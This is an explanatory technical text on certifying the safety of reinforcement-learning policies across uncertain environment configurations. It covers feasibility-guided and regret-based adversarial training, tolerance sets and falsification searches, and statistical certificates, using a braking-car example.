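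*Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* reports an example from a small simulated world. The learner stands on a platform surrounded by lava and has to find a hidden goal. It loses 1 point per step for up to 20 steps, and 15 points if it steps into the lava, which ends the episode. An adversary chooses where the goal goes and may place it in the lava, where no policy can reach it safely. Under max-min training, the adversary always does so, and the learner jumps into the lava at once because it would only lose more points by searching the platform.

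The paper's remedy, FARR, heavily penalises the adversary for choosing an infeasible configuration, meaning one in which no policy can reach a chosen return. In the lava world, this produced the best worst-case return over the reachable goals. FARR judges feasibility by training a separate policy for each configuration the adversary proposes. This takes a lot of computation, and So and colleagues point out that the training may fail on a hard but feasible configuration.

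Restricting Ω to feasible configurations makes the worst case informative again, but the excluded configurations remain dangerous. A certificate for a > 2.5 must still be combined with a reason to believe the car will not drive on ice.

### Feasibility-Guided Exploration

So and colleagues search for the feasible set while training the policy. They look for the largest subset Ω′ of Ω for which one policy is safe in every configuration in Ω′. Because the policy receives ω as an input, it can behave differently in each configuration, so the largest subset is the set of all feasible configurations. For the car, this is every a > 2.5.

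The method, Feasibility-Guided Exploration (FGE), assumes deterministic dynamics, so repeating the same actions from the same start always produces the same trajectory. One safe episode is therefore enough to prove that ω is feasible. A failed episode doesn't prove that ω is infeasible, since a better policy might have succeeded. If the dynamics are random, as with brakes that sometimes engage late, an episode may be safe only by chance.

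Each round of FGE has five steps:

1. The policy runs in a batch of configurations. With the settings used in the experiments, 88% come from an exploration distribution, 10% from a rehearsal buffer and 2% from the original distribution over Ω.
2. PPO updates the policy. The only reward is −1 for a violation, which ends the episode.
3. Every configuration with a safe episode joins a permanent list of feasible configurations.
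4. Two classifiers train on the results. One estimates whether a configuration is feasible, and the other whether the current policy is safe in it.
5. Among the listed configurations, the method picks the one in which the current policy seems least likely to be safe and adds it to the rehearsal buffer.

The exploration distribution draws from the original distribution and rejects configurations that the first classifier labels feasible, so training concentrates on those the policy has not yet solved. The rehearsal buffer keeps all past worst cases to guard against forgetting, because a policy trained only on the latest one can repeatedly forget and relearn earlier ones. A theorem from online learning guarantees convergence for this kind of averaging, but its assumptions do not hold for neural networks, as So and colleagues acknowledge.

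#### Training a classifier without reliable negative examples

The feasibility classifier learns from a mixture. A fraction α of its examples comes from the list, always with the label "feasible". The rest comes from recent episodes, with the label "feasible" if the episode was safe and "infeasible" if it was not. Let D(ω) be the density of a configuration in the list, ρ(ω) its density among recent episodes, and p(ω) the probability that the current policy is safe in it. For a listed configuration, the ideal classifier outputs the share of positive labels:

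q(ω) = [αD + (1 − α)pρ] / [αD + (1 − α)ρ].

An infeasible configuration never receives a positive label, so q is 0 and the ideal classifier never calls it feasible. A listed configuration counts as feasible when q reaches a threshold β. So and colleagues prove that this happens when

p ≥ β − (1 − β)/ζ, where ζ = (1 − α)ρ / (αD).

The experiments use α = β = 0.5. If a configuration is equally common in both sources, then ζ = 1 and the condition is p ≥ 0, so the classifier remembers that the configuration is feasible even if the current policy always fails there. If it is three times as common among recent episodes, the policy has to succeed there at least a third of the time. (The paper's main text gives the classifier's error as (1 − p)ζ, which can exceed 1. The derivation in its appendix has the correct factor, ζ/(1 + ζ).)

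The theorem describes a classifier that fits the mixture perfectly. A real network interpolates between examples, so after many safe episodes at a = 2.6 it may also classify a = 2.45 as feasible. Such errors are probably most common near the boundary of the feasible set, where they matter most.

FGE also cannot prove that a configuration is infeasible, so it keeps running episodes on infeasible ones. In ToyLevels, a test task where an agent falls past obstacles, 90% of starting positions are easy, 9.99% are infeasible and only 0.01% are hard but feasible. Once the classifier has recognised the easy positions, the hard ones make up 0.1% of the exploration distribution. They then appear in about 0.09% of all episodes, roughly nine times as often as under uniform training, but almost all other exploration episodes start from infeasible positions. The first safe episode from a hard position is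 important because it makes that position available for rehearsal.

#### What the coverage figures measure

So and colleagues compared FGE with eight other training methods, including domain randomisation, RARL and FARR. Besides ToyLevels, the main tasks were a car that shares a circular track with two others, a hopping robot near a gap between platforms, a cheetah-like robot on a moving platform, and an aircraft that must hold its place in a formation. Many of the varied parameters are starting positions or the motion of other objects, so the results give little evidence about friction, mass or delay. So and colleagues also compared FGE with three of the methods on two versions of a lunar lander that relies on images and a fuel reading.

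FGE had the highest overall safety rate. According to the paper, it covered over 50% more of the challenging conditions than the best existing method. On the harder tasks, the other methods covered 40% to 90% less than FGE. The hopping robot shows why FGE did better. As other starting positions became safe, FGE shifted up to a third of its episodes to the gap and eventually learned to recover from it. VDS, which favours configurations where several value estimates disagree, did not.

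FGE's coverage was close to 100%, but this is a share of an estimated feasible set, because the true set is unknown. The estimate includes every configuration that any tested method made safe in any run. On every main task except ToyLevels, when only one method could make a configuration safe, that method was nearly always FGE, so FGE largely determined the set it was scored against. In the braking example, if the best policy found brakes at 70 m, the estimated feasible set is a > 2.86, and that policy scores 100% even though it fails for every a between 2.5 and 2.86. The comparison between methods is more informative than the absolute rate.

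The problem requires safety for all time, but the experiments end episodes after 199 steps in ToyLevels and 1,000 in the other main tasks. A finite episode can prove permanent safety if it ends in a state that is safe forever, such as a standstill, or if the system returns exactly to an earlier state, since repeating the same actions would keep it in the loop. A hopping robot that is upright after 1,000 steps meets neither condition and might still fall later, so for such tasks "feasible" means feasible for 1,000 steps.

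The list also does not certify the final policy, because an earlier version may have produced the safe episode and later training may have undone that success. To certify the final policy, an engineer has to freeze θ and run a new evaluation.

### Regret and environment design

Another way to deal with infeasible configurations is to measure each policy against what was possible:

regret(θ, ω) = V*(ω) − J(θ, ω).

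Where every policy fails equally, regret is 0, so an adversary that looks for high regret has no reason to choose such a configuration. The minimax-regret policy is the one whose largest regret over Ω is smallest. With the earlier scoring rule, which rewards stopping close to the obstacle, the best achievable score is almost 100 on the dry and wet roads and −50 on ice:

| Braking distance (m) | Dry | Wet | Ice | Worst score | Largest regret |
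|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 99 | −50 | −50 | −50 | 150 |
| 51 | 74 | 99 | −50 | −50 | 26 |
| 80 | 45 | 70 | −50 | −50 | 55 |

The worst score ties all three policies, while regret favours braking at 51 m, which is safe on both feasible roads.

Unsupervised environment design means generating training environments automatically from a description with free parameters. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, prove that minimax regret chooses a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible if two conditions hold. Such a policy must exist, and the gap between the lowest success score and the highest failure score must be larger than the spread of scores within either class. In the table, success scores range from 45 to 100 and failure always scores −50, so the gap of 95 exceeds the spread of 55. Without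 such a gap, minimax regret may choose a policy that collides on one road because it scores better on another.

Since V* is unknown, their algorithm, PAIRED, trains a second policy, the antagonist, and uses its return to estimate V*. The adversary's reward is the antagonist's return minus the main policy's. If training reaches an equilibrium, the main policy does at least as well as the antagonist in every environment, but this is a weak guarantee when the antagonist performs poorly. Both policies may also fail at first in a hard but feasible configuration, as So and colleagues note, which makes the estimated regret 0 and removes the incentive to train there.

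Even exact regret does not certify safety. When regret is measured by margin, the policy that brakes at 80 m has zero regret on ice but still overshoots by 20 m. A policy with low regret can also be unsafe in a feasible configuration. Braking at 75 m has a regret of only 5 m on every road, but at a = 2.6 the best achievable margin is 3.1 m, so the car overshoots by 1.9 m. Since J = V* − regret, a bound on regret certifies safety only where V* is known to be larger than that bound.

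In the lava world, the regret objective produced both reachable and unreachable goals, and its worst-case return over the reachable ones was lower than FARR's. On simulated robots pushed by random forces, its results depended on the return required for a configuration to count as feasible.

### When the policy cannot observe the configuration

V*(ω) is the value of a policy that may be tailored to ω. If the policy observes ω exactly, it can use the right behaviour in each configuration, so a safe policy exists as long as every configuration in Ω is feasible. If ω is hidden, the same rule has to work in every configuration, which may be impossible even when each one is feasible on its own.

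The braking car with the 80 m sensor avoids this problem, because braking at 80 m is safe on every feasible road. Now suppose that the car also has to stop within 40 m of the obstacle, so that it does not block a junction behind it:

| Deceleration (m/s²) | Braking distances that meet both requirements |
|---|---|
| 8 | between 25 and 65 m |
| 4 | above 50 m, up to 80 m |
| 2.6 | above 76.9 m, up to 80 m |

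Each road is feasible, but no single braking distance works on all three. Braking at 60 m works on the first two roads, and braking at 78 m works on the last two. The largest subset of roads that a fixed braking distance can handle is therefore not unique.

A policy with memory can solve this problem by braking briefly at 80 m, measuring the deceleration and releasing the brakes if the road is dry. This works because the test is harmless on all of the roads. A policy cannot test the environment this way if its first action is irrevocable. In the earlier task with one attempt at action A or B, a policy that is given the environment's identity always succeeds, but one that is not can guarantee a success probability of only 0.5.

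The information a policy can gather from safe tests also limits what it can guarantee. *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two card games. In the first, a card is missing from the deck, and the player may look at a random card and reshuffle as many times as they like before naming the missing one. Drawing until 51 different cards have appeared identifies it with probability 1. In the second, the deck has one duplicate card, which the player must name. The card drawn most often is probably the duplicate, and more draws raise that probability, but never to 1. The player can therefore meet a required success probability of 0.999 in both games, but can meet a requirement of 1 only in the first.

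Finding such policies is hard. In *Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs*, van der Vegt, Jansen and Junges (2023) prove that deciding whether one policy reaches a goal with probability 1 in every environment on a list is PSPACE-complete, and that the policy may need memory exponential in the number of environments. Their algorithm uses the fact that once an observation rules out an environment, it stays ruled out, so the set of possible environments can only shrink. Chatterjee and colleagues show that the corresponding problem for staying safe is also PSPACE-complete.

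Hidden configurations also weaken regret as a training objective. Regret compares the policy with one tailored to ω, so some of it may be unavoidable. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls this part irreducible regret. In the task with one attempt, the largest regret is at least 0.5. If a third, recognisable environment is added in which success is easy, a policy that succeeds there only half the time also has a regret of 0.5, so minimax regret does not favour one that does better there. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) found that regret-based training performed poorly in many environments for this reason. Its method, ReMiDi, continues to reduce regret in the remaining environments once the largest regret cannot fall further.

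In practice, a machine often has an estimate of ω, which may be wrong. Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, measured the effect of such errors on a car near the limit of its grip. They trained one safety value function for friction coefficients from 0.4 to 2.0 and used it in a filter that corrects the driver's commands to keep the car within a corridor. In simulation, the filter prevented all violations when it received the true friction. With a true friction of 0.92, errors of about 0.1 did no harm, but the car left the corridor in 40% of trials when the estimate was 0.2 too low and in 43% when it was 0.2 too high. With errors of 0.3, the car left the corridor in roughly 90% of trials.

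Assuming a slippery road is not always cautious, because an estimate that is too low fails when the filter's corrections no longer suit the car's actual grip. On a more slippery road, with a true friction of 0.72, overestimating friction by 0.2 led to violations in 73% of trials, and underestimating it by 0.2 led to violations in 17%. Tests on a full-size car used smaller errors, with assumed values from 0.80 to 1.00 on a surface with friction of about 0.92. The car stayed inside the corridor every time, even when a professional driver tried to leave it.

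Sahin and colleagues also tried a filter that uses the lowest safety value over a band of 10% on either side of the assumed friction. It had no violations in simulation when the assumed friction was correct, and on unfamiliar tracks it reduced the average speed from 13.07 to 12.66 m/s. But a positive minimum over the band proves only that each friction value has some safe command, and these commands may conflict, since the car may need to steer left at one friction value and right at another.

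## The set of configurations a policy tolerates

To compute a worst-case value, an engineer first has to fix the configuration set Ω. It is often more useful to fix the policy and find out where it is safe. The tolerance set of a policy contains every configuration in which the policy meets its specification:

T(θ) = all ω in Ω with J(θ, ω) ≥ 0,

where J is the lowest margin of any trajectory. For the car that brakes at 60 m, the margin 60 − 200/a is at least 0 when a is at least 3.33 m/s², so the car tolerates every road with at least that much grip. (The strict requirement gap > 0 excludes the boundary itself.)

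The worst-case margin over a set of roads is non-negative exactly when the whole set lies inside the tolerance set T(θ). T(θ) is therefore the largest set of roads for which the policy can be truthfully certified. With the 80 m sensor, every road with a above 2.5 is feasible, so a better policy could also tolerate roads with a between 2.5 and 3.33.

Zhang and colleagues define tolerance this way. They note that the set can have an irregular shape or split into separate pieces, and that computing it exactly is intractable for a neural network in a random environment. The smallest breaking deviation, the distance from the nominal configuration to the nearest failure, is a single number and easier to estimate. If the nominal road is dry, with a = 8 m/s², this distance is 8 − 3.33 = 4.67 m/s², and the car is safe on every road that deviates from nominal by less.

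The distance to the nearest failure does not give its direction. Suppose again that the car must also stop within 40 m of the obstacle. Braking at 60 m then works only for a between 3.33 and 10 m/s². The nearest failure is now a road with more grip, 2 m/s² from nominal, so an engineer who tested only slippery roads would miss it.

*NeuroSymbolic Robustness Analysis for Discrete Systems with Respect to Transition Deviations* (2026) studies systems with a finite number of states and defines a deviation as a set of extra transitions between those states, rather than a change in a number. A constraint based on knowledge of the system rules out physically impossible deviations. This definition covers some failures that other methods exclude by requiring every environment to allow the same transitions, but only if the model already includes the states involved.

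### How scaling decides which deviation is smallest

With two or more parameters, a distance requires a common scale. Suppose that the brakes may engage t seconds late, with the same delay in every run of a given configuration. The margin is then 60 − 20t − 200/a, and on the dry road the car tolerates a delay of up to 1.75 seconds. The nearest failure, measured by ordinary straight-line distance from a = 8 and t = 0, depends on the units:

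| Scale | Deceleration at the nearest failure (m/s²) | Delay at the nearest failure (s) |
|---|---|---|
| m/s² and seconds | 7.7 | 1.7 |
| m/s² and milliseconds | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| Fractions of a 6 m/s² range and a 2 s range | 4.5 | 0.8 |

The car and its policy are the same in all three rows, but the weakness appears to be the brakes in the first row, the road in the second and a combination in the third. Tests that change one parameter at a time can easily miss the combination, because a deceleration of 4.5 m/s² alone leaves about 16 m to spare, and a delay of 0.8 seconds on the dry road leaves 19 m.

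Dividing each parameter by its plausible range removes the units, but the engineer still has to choose the range. If the engineer doubles the range for the delay, the same delay counts half as much. For friction and mass, ratios often make more sense than differences. On a linear scale, halving a friction coefficient of 1 is half as large a change as doubling it, while on a logarithmic scale the two changes are equal. *ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026), a framework for testing robot arms before deployment, uses a logarithmic scale for both friction and mass.

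Zhang and colleagues focus on the nearest failure, reasoning that small deviations are more likely in practice. This is true only if the scale used to measure deviations reflects how likely each one is. An icy road is 6 m/s² away from a dry one and may occur every winter, while a brake delay of 1.7 seconds may never occur.

### Two nested searches

Falsification is the search for a case in which a system violates its specification. In tolerance falsification, the case is a configuration, and the search should find one as close to nominal as possible. Zhang and colleagues use two searches, one inside the other:

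1. The outer search proposes a batch of configurations.
2. For each configuration, the inner search runs the policy repeatedly and looks for the trajectory with the lowest margin.
3. The outer search scores each configuration by its distance from nominal and the margin found, then proposes a new batch based on the scores.

Both searches use CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm that draws candidates from a bell-shaped distribution and gradually shifts and reshapes it towards the better ones. It needs only simulation results, so it works when neither the simulator nor the policy can be inspected.

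A single search that minimizes the sum of the margin and the distance can favor a severe failure far away over a slight failure nearby. For the braking car, the sum is about −0.6 + 4.7 = 4.1 at a = 3.3 and −40 + 6 = −34 at a = 2. The search would therefore move toward the icy configurations, although the nearest failure is just below a = 3.33.

Zhang and colleagues also add a heuristic for cases where the margin gives little guidance. A policy tends to overfit to its training configuration, so they expect its behaviour to change as it approaches failure. They take the worst trajectory found in the nominal configuration and the worst one in the candidate configuration, treat each as a long list of numbers, and compute the cosine similarity:

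similarity = (τ · τ₀) / (‖τ‖ ‖τ₀‖).

A cosine similarity of 1 means that the two lists are proportional. In CarRun, the task with a car between two safety boundaries, two configurations had nearly equal distances from nominal (0.190 and 0.184) and nearly equal margins (0.130 and 0.125), but their similarities were 0.900 and 0.995. The first had changed the car's behaviour more, so the heuristic directs the search towards it. Cosine similarity ignores scale, so it would still be 1 if a change in configuration doubled every number in the trajectory.

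Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on six simulated systems, with three runs per method and 10,000 simulations per run. The nested searches divided these into 100 configurations with 100 simulations each. The smallest normalised distance at which each method found a violation was:

| System | Single search | Nested searches | Nested searches with heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 0.300 | 0.285 | 0.256 |
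| Lunar lander | none found | 0.026 | 0.020 |
| CarCircle | 0.143 | 0.102 | 0.068 |
| CarRun | 0.191 | 0.161 | 0.156 |
| Cruise control | not applicable | 0.110 | 0.138 |
| Water tank | 0.299 | 0.296 | 0.319 |

The nested searches found closer failures than the single search on all five systems where the two could be compared, though only barely closer on the water tank. The heuristic found closer failures on four systems but did worse on cruise control and the water tank. It raised the number of violations on five of the six systems, for example from 22 to 57 on CarCircle, where a car has to circle between two walls. But the number of violations is a poor measure of success. On the water tank, the single search found 300 violations and the nested searches found 54, yet their nearest violations were almost equally far away.

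Some of these differences may be due to chance. An earlier version of the work, *Investigating Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023), reports each run separately. On the water tank, three runs of the nested search found nearest failures at 0.43, 0.34 and 0.30. This spread is larger than any gap between methods in the table for that system.

An engineer can use the failures to improve the policy. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) searches for scenarios in which a ship's controller violates a signal temporal logic specification and adds them to training. Retraining changes θ and therefore the tolerance set, so the engineer has to search again.

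### What an unsuccessful search leaves open

A violation found in simulation proves that the policy does not tolerate that simulated configuration. A search that finds no violation does not prove that there are none, because the outer search may never have tried a failing configuration, or the inner search may have missed the failing trajectory in one that was tried. If the policy fails in 1% of configurations, 100 configurations drawn independently at random will include no failing ones with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

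On the lunar lander, the single search ran 30,000 simulations over three runs and found no violation. The nested searches ran the same number and found 74, one of them in a configuration very close to nominal. In the 2023 experiments, random sampling found no violation in two of three runs on a cruise-control system with a conventional controller, while CMA-ES found at least one in every run. Neither method found any in a fuel-control system, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that it is always robust in the range they tested. A finer grid of 400 configurations supports this conclusion but does not prove it.

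For the same reason, every distance in the table is an upper limit on the smallest deviation that breaks the policy. The distance for the CarCircle policy shrank from 0.143 to 0.102 to 0.068 because the searches improved, not because the policy became less robust. A still better search might find a failure at an even smaller distance. A team that uses a weaker search will therefore report the same policy as more robust.

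A certificate needs a lower limit on the distance to the nearest failure. Das, Monir and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems*, compute such a limit for systems with known equations. The disturbance they consider can change at every moment but never exceeds a size ε. They first bound how far it can push the system from its undisturbed path, then look for the largest ε at which the specification still holds. In the simplest case, x′ = −x + d, a disturbance d of size at most ε moves x by at most ε(1 − e^(−t)) after time t. If the undisturbed path always stays at least 2 units inside the allowed range, the system tolerates every disturbance of size up to 2. This calculation is not available for a neural network acting in a simulator that nobody can write down as equations.

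The 2023 experiments also suggest that learned policies are harder to search than conventional controllers. The conventional controllers often had larger safe regions, and their margins usually fell gradually towards the boundary, whereas the margins of learned policies could drop abruptly. On the water tank, for example, the margin went from positive to negative almost at once as the inflow rate changed. Zhang and colleagues observed this in a handful of controllers and do not present it as a systematic comparison. If it holds more widely, a comfortable margin at one configuration is weak evidence that a neural network policy is safe at neighbouring configurations.

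### Mapping the boundary

Other researchers try to locate the whole boundary of the tolerance set. *WorldFailBench* (2026) starts from simulated scenes in which a robot policy succeeds. With the policy's weights fixed, it then changes the position, orientation or size of one object, one factor at a time. In one of its two simulators, it changes position in steps of 2 cm, rotation in steps of 10° and the scale factor in steps of 0.1, so it can locate a boundary only to within one step.

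Kim varies eight parameters together, including friction, mass, object size and the number of obstacles. The first stage runs 20,000 simulated episodes spread evenly over the ranges, half with each of two robot arms. The second stage runs 10,000 more with one of the arms, in the region where the first stage had success rates between 30% and 70%. Each configuration gets only one episode, so Kim fits a statistical model to pool the results. For that arm, the model puts the boundary at a friction coefficient of

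μ = (1.469 + 0.419m) / (3.691 − 1.400m)

for an object of mass m kilograms. This gives about 0.56 for half a kilogram and 0.82 for one kilogram. Above roughly 1.4 kg, it exceeds 1.2, the highest friction tested.

A formula like this is a useful guide to where failures begin, but it does not describe a safe region, because the robot succeeds only half the time at the boundary, far below any reasonable safety requirement. Given a random failure and a random success, the model assigns the higher risk to the failure only 78% of the time. The controller was also a hand-written script rather than a learned policy.

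Kim tested learned policies on a separate set of 68 scenarios. One policy, a neural network that controls a robot from images and instructions, succeeded in 97.65% of episodes in its benchmark's simulator but failed all 68 scenarios in Kim's. The six other learned models Kim tested also failed every scenario. This uniform failure may come from a mismatch in how the models connect to the simulator, which a buyer would also need to know about. A tolerance set covers only the parameters the engineer lists, and these rarely include the choice of simulator.

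### A statistical test for each configuration

*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) tests far fewer configurations and runs 10,000 episodes in each. It considers a company that buys a policy and can only send it observations and receive actions. The company wants to know the policy's operational design domain, the set of operating conditions for which it can approve the policy.

An episode counts as a failure if the policy does not complete its task or if its total safety cost exceeds a limit of 100. One policy for a four-legged robot exceeded the limit in 97.5% of normal episodes. With noise added to its observations, it never exceeded the limit, but its task failure rate rose from 16% to 86%. A test of safety costs alone would have rated the noisy condition as perfect, because a robot that stops early has little opportunity to exceed the limit.

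The observed failure rate can be lower than the true rate by luck, so GS and colleagues compute a Clopper–Pearson upper bound. If the policy fails k of N independent episodes, the bound is the failure probability p at which k or fewer failures would occur with probability δ. For 90% confidence, δ is 0.1. With no failures, p satisfies (1 − p)ᴺ = 0.1, and N = 45 gives p ≈ 0.0499. Thus 45 safe episodes on the dry road are enough to state with 90% confidence that the braking car fails there at most 5% of the time. The bound is valid for any number of episodes, whereas common approximations based on the bell curve are unreliable when failures are rare.

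Each failure increases the number of episodes required. A policy that fails once needs 77 episodes to show a failure probability below 5%, one that fails ten times needs 306, and one that fails 100 times needs 2,275. GS and colleagues suggest saving effort by adding episodes only while a pass still seems possible. However, a tester who stops at the first favourable result gives the policy several chances to pass by luck. If the true failure probability is just above 5% and the tester checks after 45 episodes and again after 77, the chance of a wrong pass is about 14%, not 10%.

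Testing many configurations creates a similar problem. If each of nine bounds has a 10% chance of being wrong (δ = 0.1), the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 90%. The Bonferroni correction divides δ by the number of configurations. Each bound then has at most a 1.1% chance of being wrong, and all nine hold with at least 90% confidence.

GS and colleagues approve a configuration if its corrected bound is at most 5%. In SafetyCar, where a simulated car has to reach a goal, the best of four policies failed 4.60% of nominal episodes, but they rejected it because its corrected bound was 5.10%. It would have passed separate tests for task failures and safety violations, with bounds of 1.95% and 3.41%. It would also have passed the combined test without the correction for nine configurations, with a bound of about 4.9%. The 10,000 episodes therefore did not rule out a failure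 rate above 5% at the required confidence, but the rejection does not show that the rate is above 5%.

The correction also does not cover all 75 settings for each SafetyCar policy at once, because GS and colleagues apply it separately to each of seven kinds of change. The results for each kind of change hold with 90% confidence, but the guaranteed confidence that all seven hold together is only 1 − 7 × 0.1 = 30%. A buyer who tests several policies and chooses one that passes should correct for that choice as well.

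### Mass, friction, delay and noise

The same SafetyCar policy, trained with a limit on its average safety cost, gave these results:

| Change | Settings passed | Observed failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mass and friction at 0.75, 1 or 1.25 times nominal | 0 of 9 | 4.6–5.3% |
| Delay of 0, 1, 2 or 5 steps, with or without action noise | 7 of 12 | 4.0–4.9% |
| Gaussian noise on actions only | 2 of 2 | 4.4% |
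| Gaussian noise on observations, with or without action noise | 0 of 6 | 74–84% |
| Different course layout, with or without action noise | 0 of 6 | 15–19% |

The policy is approved with noisy actuators or a delay of five steps but not in its nominal configuration, which is an artefact of the threshold. With 10,000 episodes, a failure rate near 5% has a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points, so most of the differences in the first three rows could be chance. A second sample of the nominal configuration, from the mass and friction tests, had a failure rate of 4.81%, compared with 4.60% in the first. The policy is close to the limit in all three rows, and a pass does not mean it is safer there. GS and colleagues describe the policy as unreliable under delay, but in their results it passed all six settings with a delay of two or five steps.

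The effects of observation noise and layout are far too large to be chance. A delay of five steps had the opposite effect on a SafetyCar policy trained without a safety limit, reducing its failure rate from 19.5% to 12.4%, and this change is also far too large to be chance. Moving away from the nominal configuration does not always make a policy less safe, so a search outwards from nominal cannot rely on failures becoming steadily more common.

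The tests with adversarial noise are harder to interpret. Random uniform noise of size 0.05 on the observations made the policy fail in 56% of episodes, while an attack of size 0.06 left the failure rate at 4.7%. On the same scale, the worst disturbance of size 0.06 would be at least as harmful as random noise of size 0.05, so either the scales differ or the attack was far from the worst case. Passing this test is therefore evidence only that the policy tolerates this attack method, since other disturbances of the same size could be more harmful.

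The tolerance set also depends on the safety budget. The policy was trained with a limit of 25 on its average cost, but the test allowed 100 per episode. Lowering the test budget to 25 raises the upper bound on the same policy's failure rate, averaged over the nine adversarial settings, from 5.15% to 46%.

GS and colleagues also compute a lower bound on the average reward, using Hoeffding's inequality:

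average reward ≥ observed average − (b − a) √(ln(1/δ) / 2N),

where a and b are the lowest and highest possible rewards for an episode. On a related task with a simpler robot, one policy had an observed average of 26.45 and a lower bound of −273.54. The gap of 300 points implies an assumed range of 20,000 between a and b, although typical rewards were around 26. Such a bound says almost nothing about performance. Because the gap shrinks with the square root of N, reducing it to one point would take 900 million episodes. For the four-legged robot, the same gap is acceptable, since the best policy's average reward was 2,863 and its lower bound 2,563.

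GS and colleagues trained each algorithm with only one random seed per task. Their results are therefore not enough to rank the algorithms, since another seed might produce a policy that fails much more or much less often. Using one seed does not weaken a certificate for one of the resulting policies, because the policy under test is fixed.

Each certificate also applies only to the configuration tested. Even if the car had passed at 0.75, 1 and 1.25 times the nominal mass, the results would not cover 0.9 times, because a claim about the values in between needs a proof or a limit on how quickly the failure probability can change with mass. The results also would not give the failure rate for a car whose mass varies from trip to trip. Measuring that rate requires episodes with masses drawn from the distribution that will occur in use.

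## Certificates from randomly sampled configurations

If an engineer can sample configurations from the distribution that will occur in use, they can use test results on those samples to calculate a bound on the violation risk, which is the probability that a new configuration gives a value below the required level. They can do this without a formula for the distribution, a model of the machine or access to the policy's weights.

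### The N-sample guarantee

For a fixed policy and required level, let r be the violation risk, the probability that the policy falls short of the level in a randomly drawn configuration. The policy reaches the level in all of N independently drawn configurations with probability (1 − r)ᴺ, which is below (1 − ε)ᴺ if r is above ε. An engineer who states that the risk is at most ε only if the policy passes all N tests therefore makes a false statement with probability at most (1 − ε)ᴺ.

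For ε = 5% and N = 59, this is 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.0485, so 59 clean tests give 95% confidence in a violation risk of at most 5%. Other combinations need these numbers of clean tests:

| Risk bound ε | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% takes about 50% more tests, but dividing the risk bound by ten takes ten times as many. At 95% confidence, a risk bound of one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure.

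Suppose the deceleration a of the car that brakes at 60 m is uniform between 2 and 8 m/s². The car fails when a is below 3.33 m/s², which is the case on 22% of roads. Ten random tests would still all pass with probability 0.778¹⁰, or 8%. With 59 tests, that probability is less than one in two million.

The risk in such a certificate is the probability that the car fails on the next road it meets, while the confidence refers to the random draw of roads for the test. If this car passes ten tests, its risk is still 22%. Ten passes support a risk bound of 26% at 95% confidence, which is true of this car, but they support a bound of 5% at only 40% confidence, since 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40. The same data can support several pairs of numbers. After 299 tests without a failure, an engineer can state a risk of at most 1% with 95% confidence, or a risk of at most 5% with more than 99.9999% confidence.

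A test that allows no failures rejects many acceptable policies. A car that brakes at 90 m fails on 3.7% of these roads, so its risk is below 5%, but it passes all 59 tests only 11% of the time. To pass 90% of the time, a policy needs a risk below about 0.2%. A Clopper–Pearson bound lets engineers allow a few failures if they run more tests.

The engineer can also use the tests to set the guaranteed level, by recording 59 margins and taking the lowest. On the most slippery 5% of roads, a is below 2.3 and the margin is below −27 m. The lowest of the 59 margins is above −27 m only if none of these roads were sampled, which happens with probability 0.95⁵⁹. Otherwise, at least 95% of roads give a margin no worse than the lowest one recorded. The confidence is the same as before, even though the engineer chose the level after seeing the results.

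If each test is a single episode whose outcome is partly random, the certificate bounds the share of episodes that fail. A policy that fails in 4% of episodes on every road has the same chance of passing as one that always fails on 4% of roads and never on the others.

### Verifying before and after learning

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees Satisfying Temporal Logic Specifications* uses the guarantee to let a robot learn without giving up a safety requirement. The method starts from an existing controller, which may be a black box, and has three steps:

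1. Verify the controller with noise. At every time step, the simulation adds a random correction from a small set to the controller's command. If the lowest score over N random runs is not negative, the set passes. The engineer enlarges the set until it fails and keeps the largest one that passed.
2. Train a policy that chooses the corrections itself, always from this set. The reward covers only performance.
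3. Verify the trained policy with N new runs.

The third step is necessary because the learned corrections are not random. In the experiment, the trained policy mostly chose corrections near the edge of the set, where random noise almost never stays for a whole run. The third step also makes up for a statistical weakness of the first, in which each enlarged set is another chance to pass by luck.

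The experiment used a small wheeled robot that drives to a goal while an obstacle moves nearby. Whenever the two are on course to come within 0.4 m of each other in the next second, the robot must turn in a prescribed direction. The 50 runs differed in their starting conditions. With ε = 5%, the confidence is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 92.3%. The lowest score was 0.276 for the controller with random corrections and 0.221 for the trained policy, so both passed.

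A run that violates the requirement scores −1, and any other run scores between 0 and 2 depending on how close the robot gets to the goal and how quickly. The lowest score, 0.221, therefore shows that none of the 50 runs violated the requirement, but it doesn't measure how near any of them came to doing so, as a margin usually would.

The gain from learning was small. Over 200 runs, the trained policy had a mean score of 0.78 and the original controller 0.76, with standard deviations above 0.3, so the difference could be due to chance. The corrections could change the speed by at most 0.002 m/s and the turning rate by at most 0.01 rad/s, which left little room for improvement. On physical robots, the paper reports one run of the trained policy, which scored 0.114, and one of the original controller, which scored 0.089. Both scores are below the lowest in simulation. The certificates allow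 5% of runs to score lower and cover only the simulated robot, so these results don't contradict them.

### Policies trained on the samples

The formula assumes that the tests played no part in choosing the policy, but it can still hold when they did. Suppose an engineer draws N roads and picks the latest braking point that is safe on all of them. Only the most slippery of the N roads determines this point, so the car fails on a new road only if that road is more slippery than all N. The probability that more than a fraction ε of roads are more slippery than all N is still at most (1 − ε)ᴺ. When a policy has more parameters, training can fit it to many samples at once, so good results on those samples are weaker evidence about a new one.

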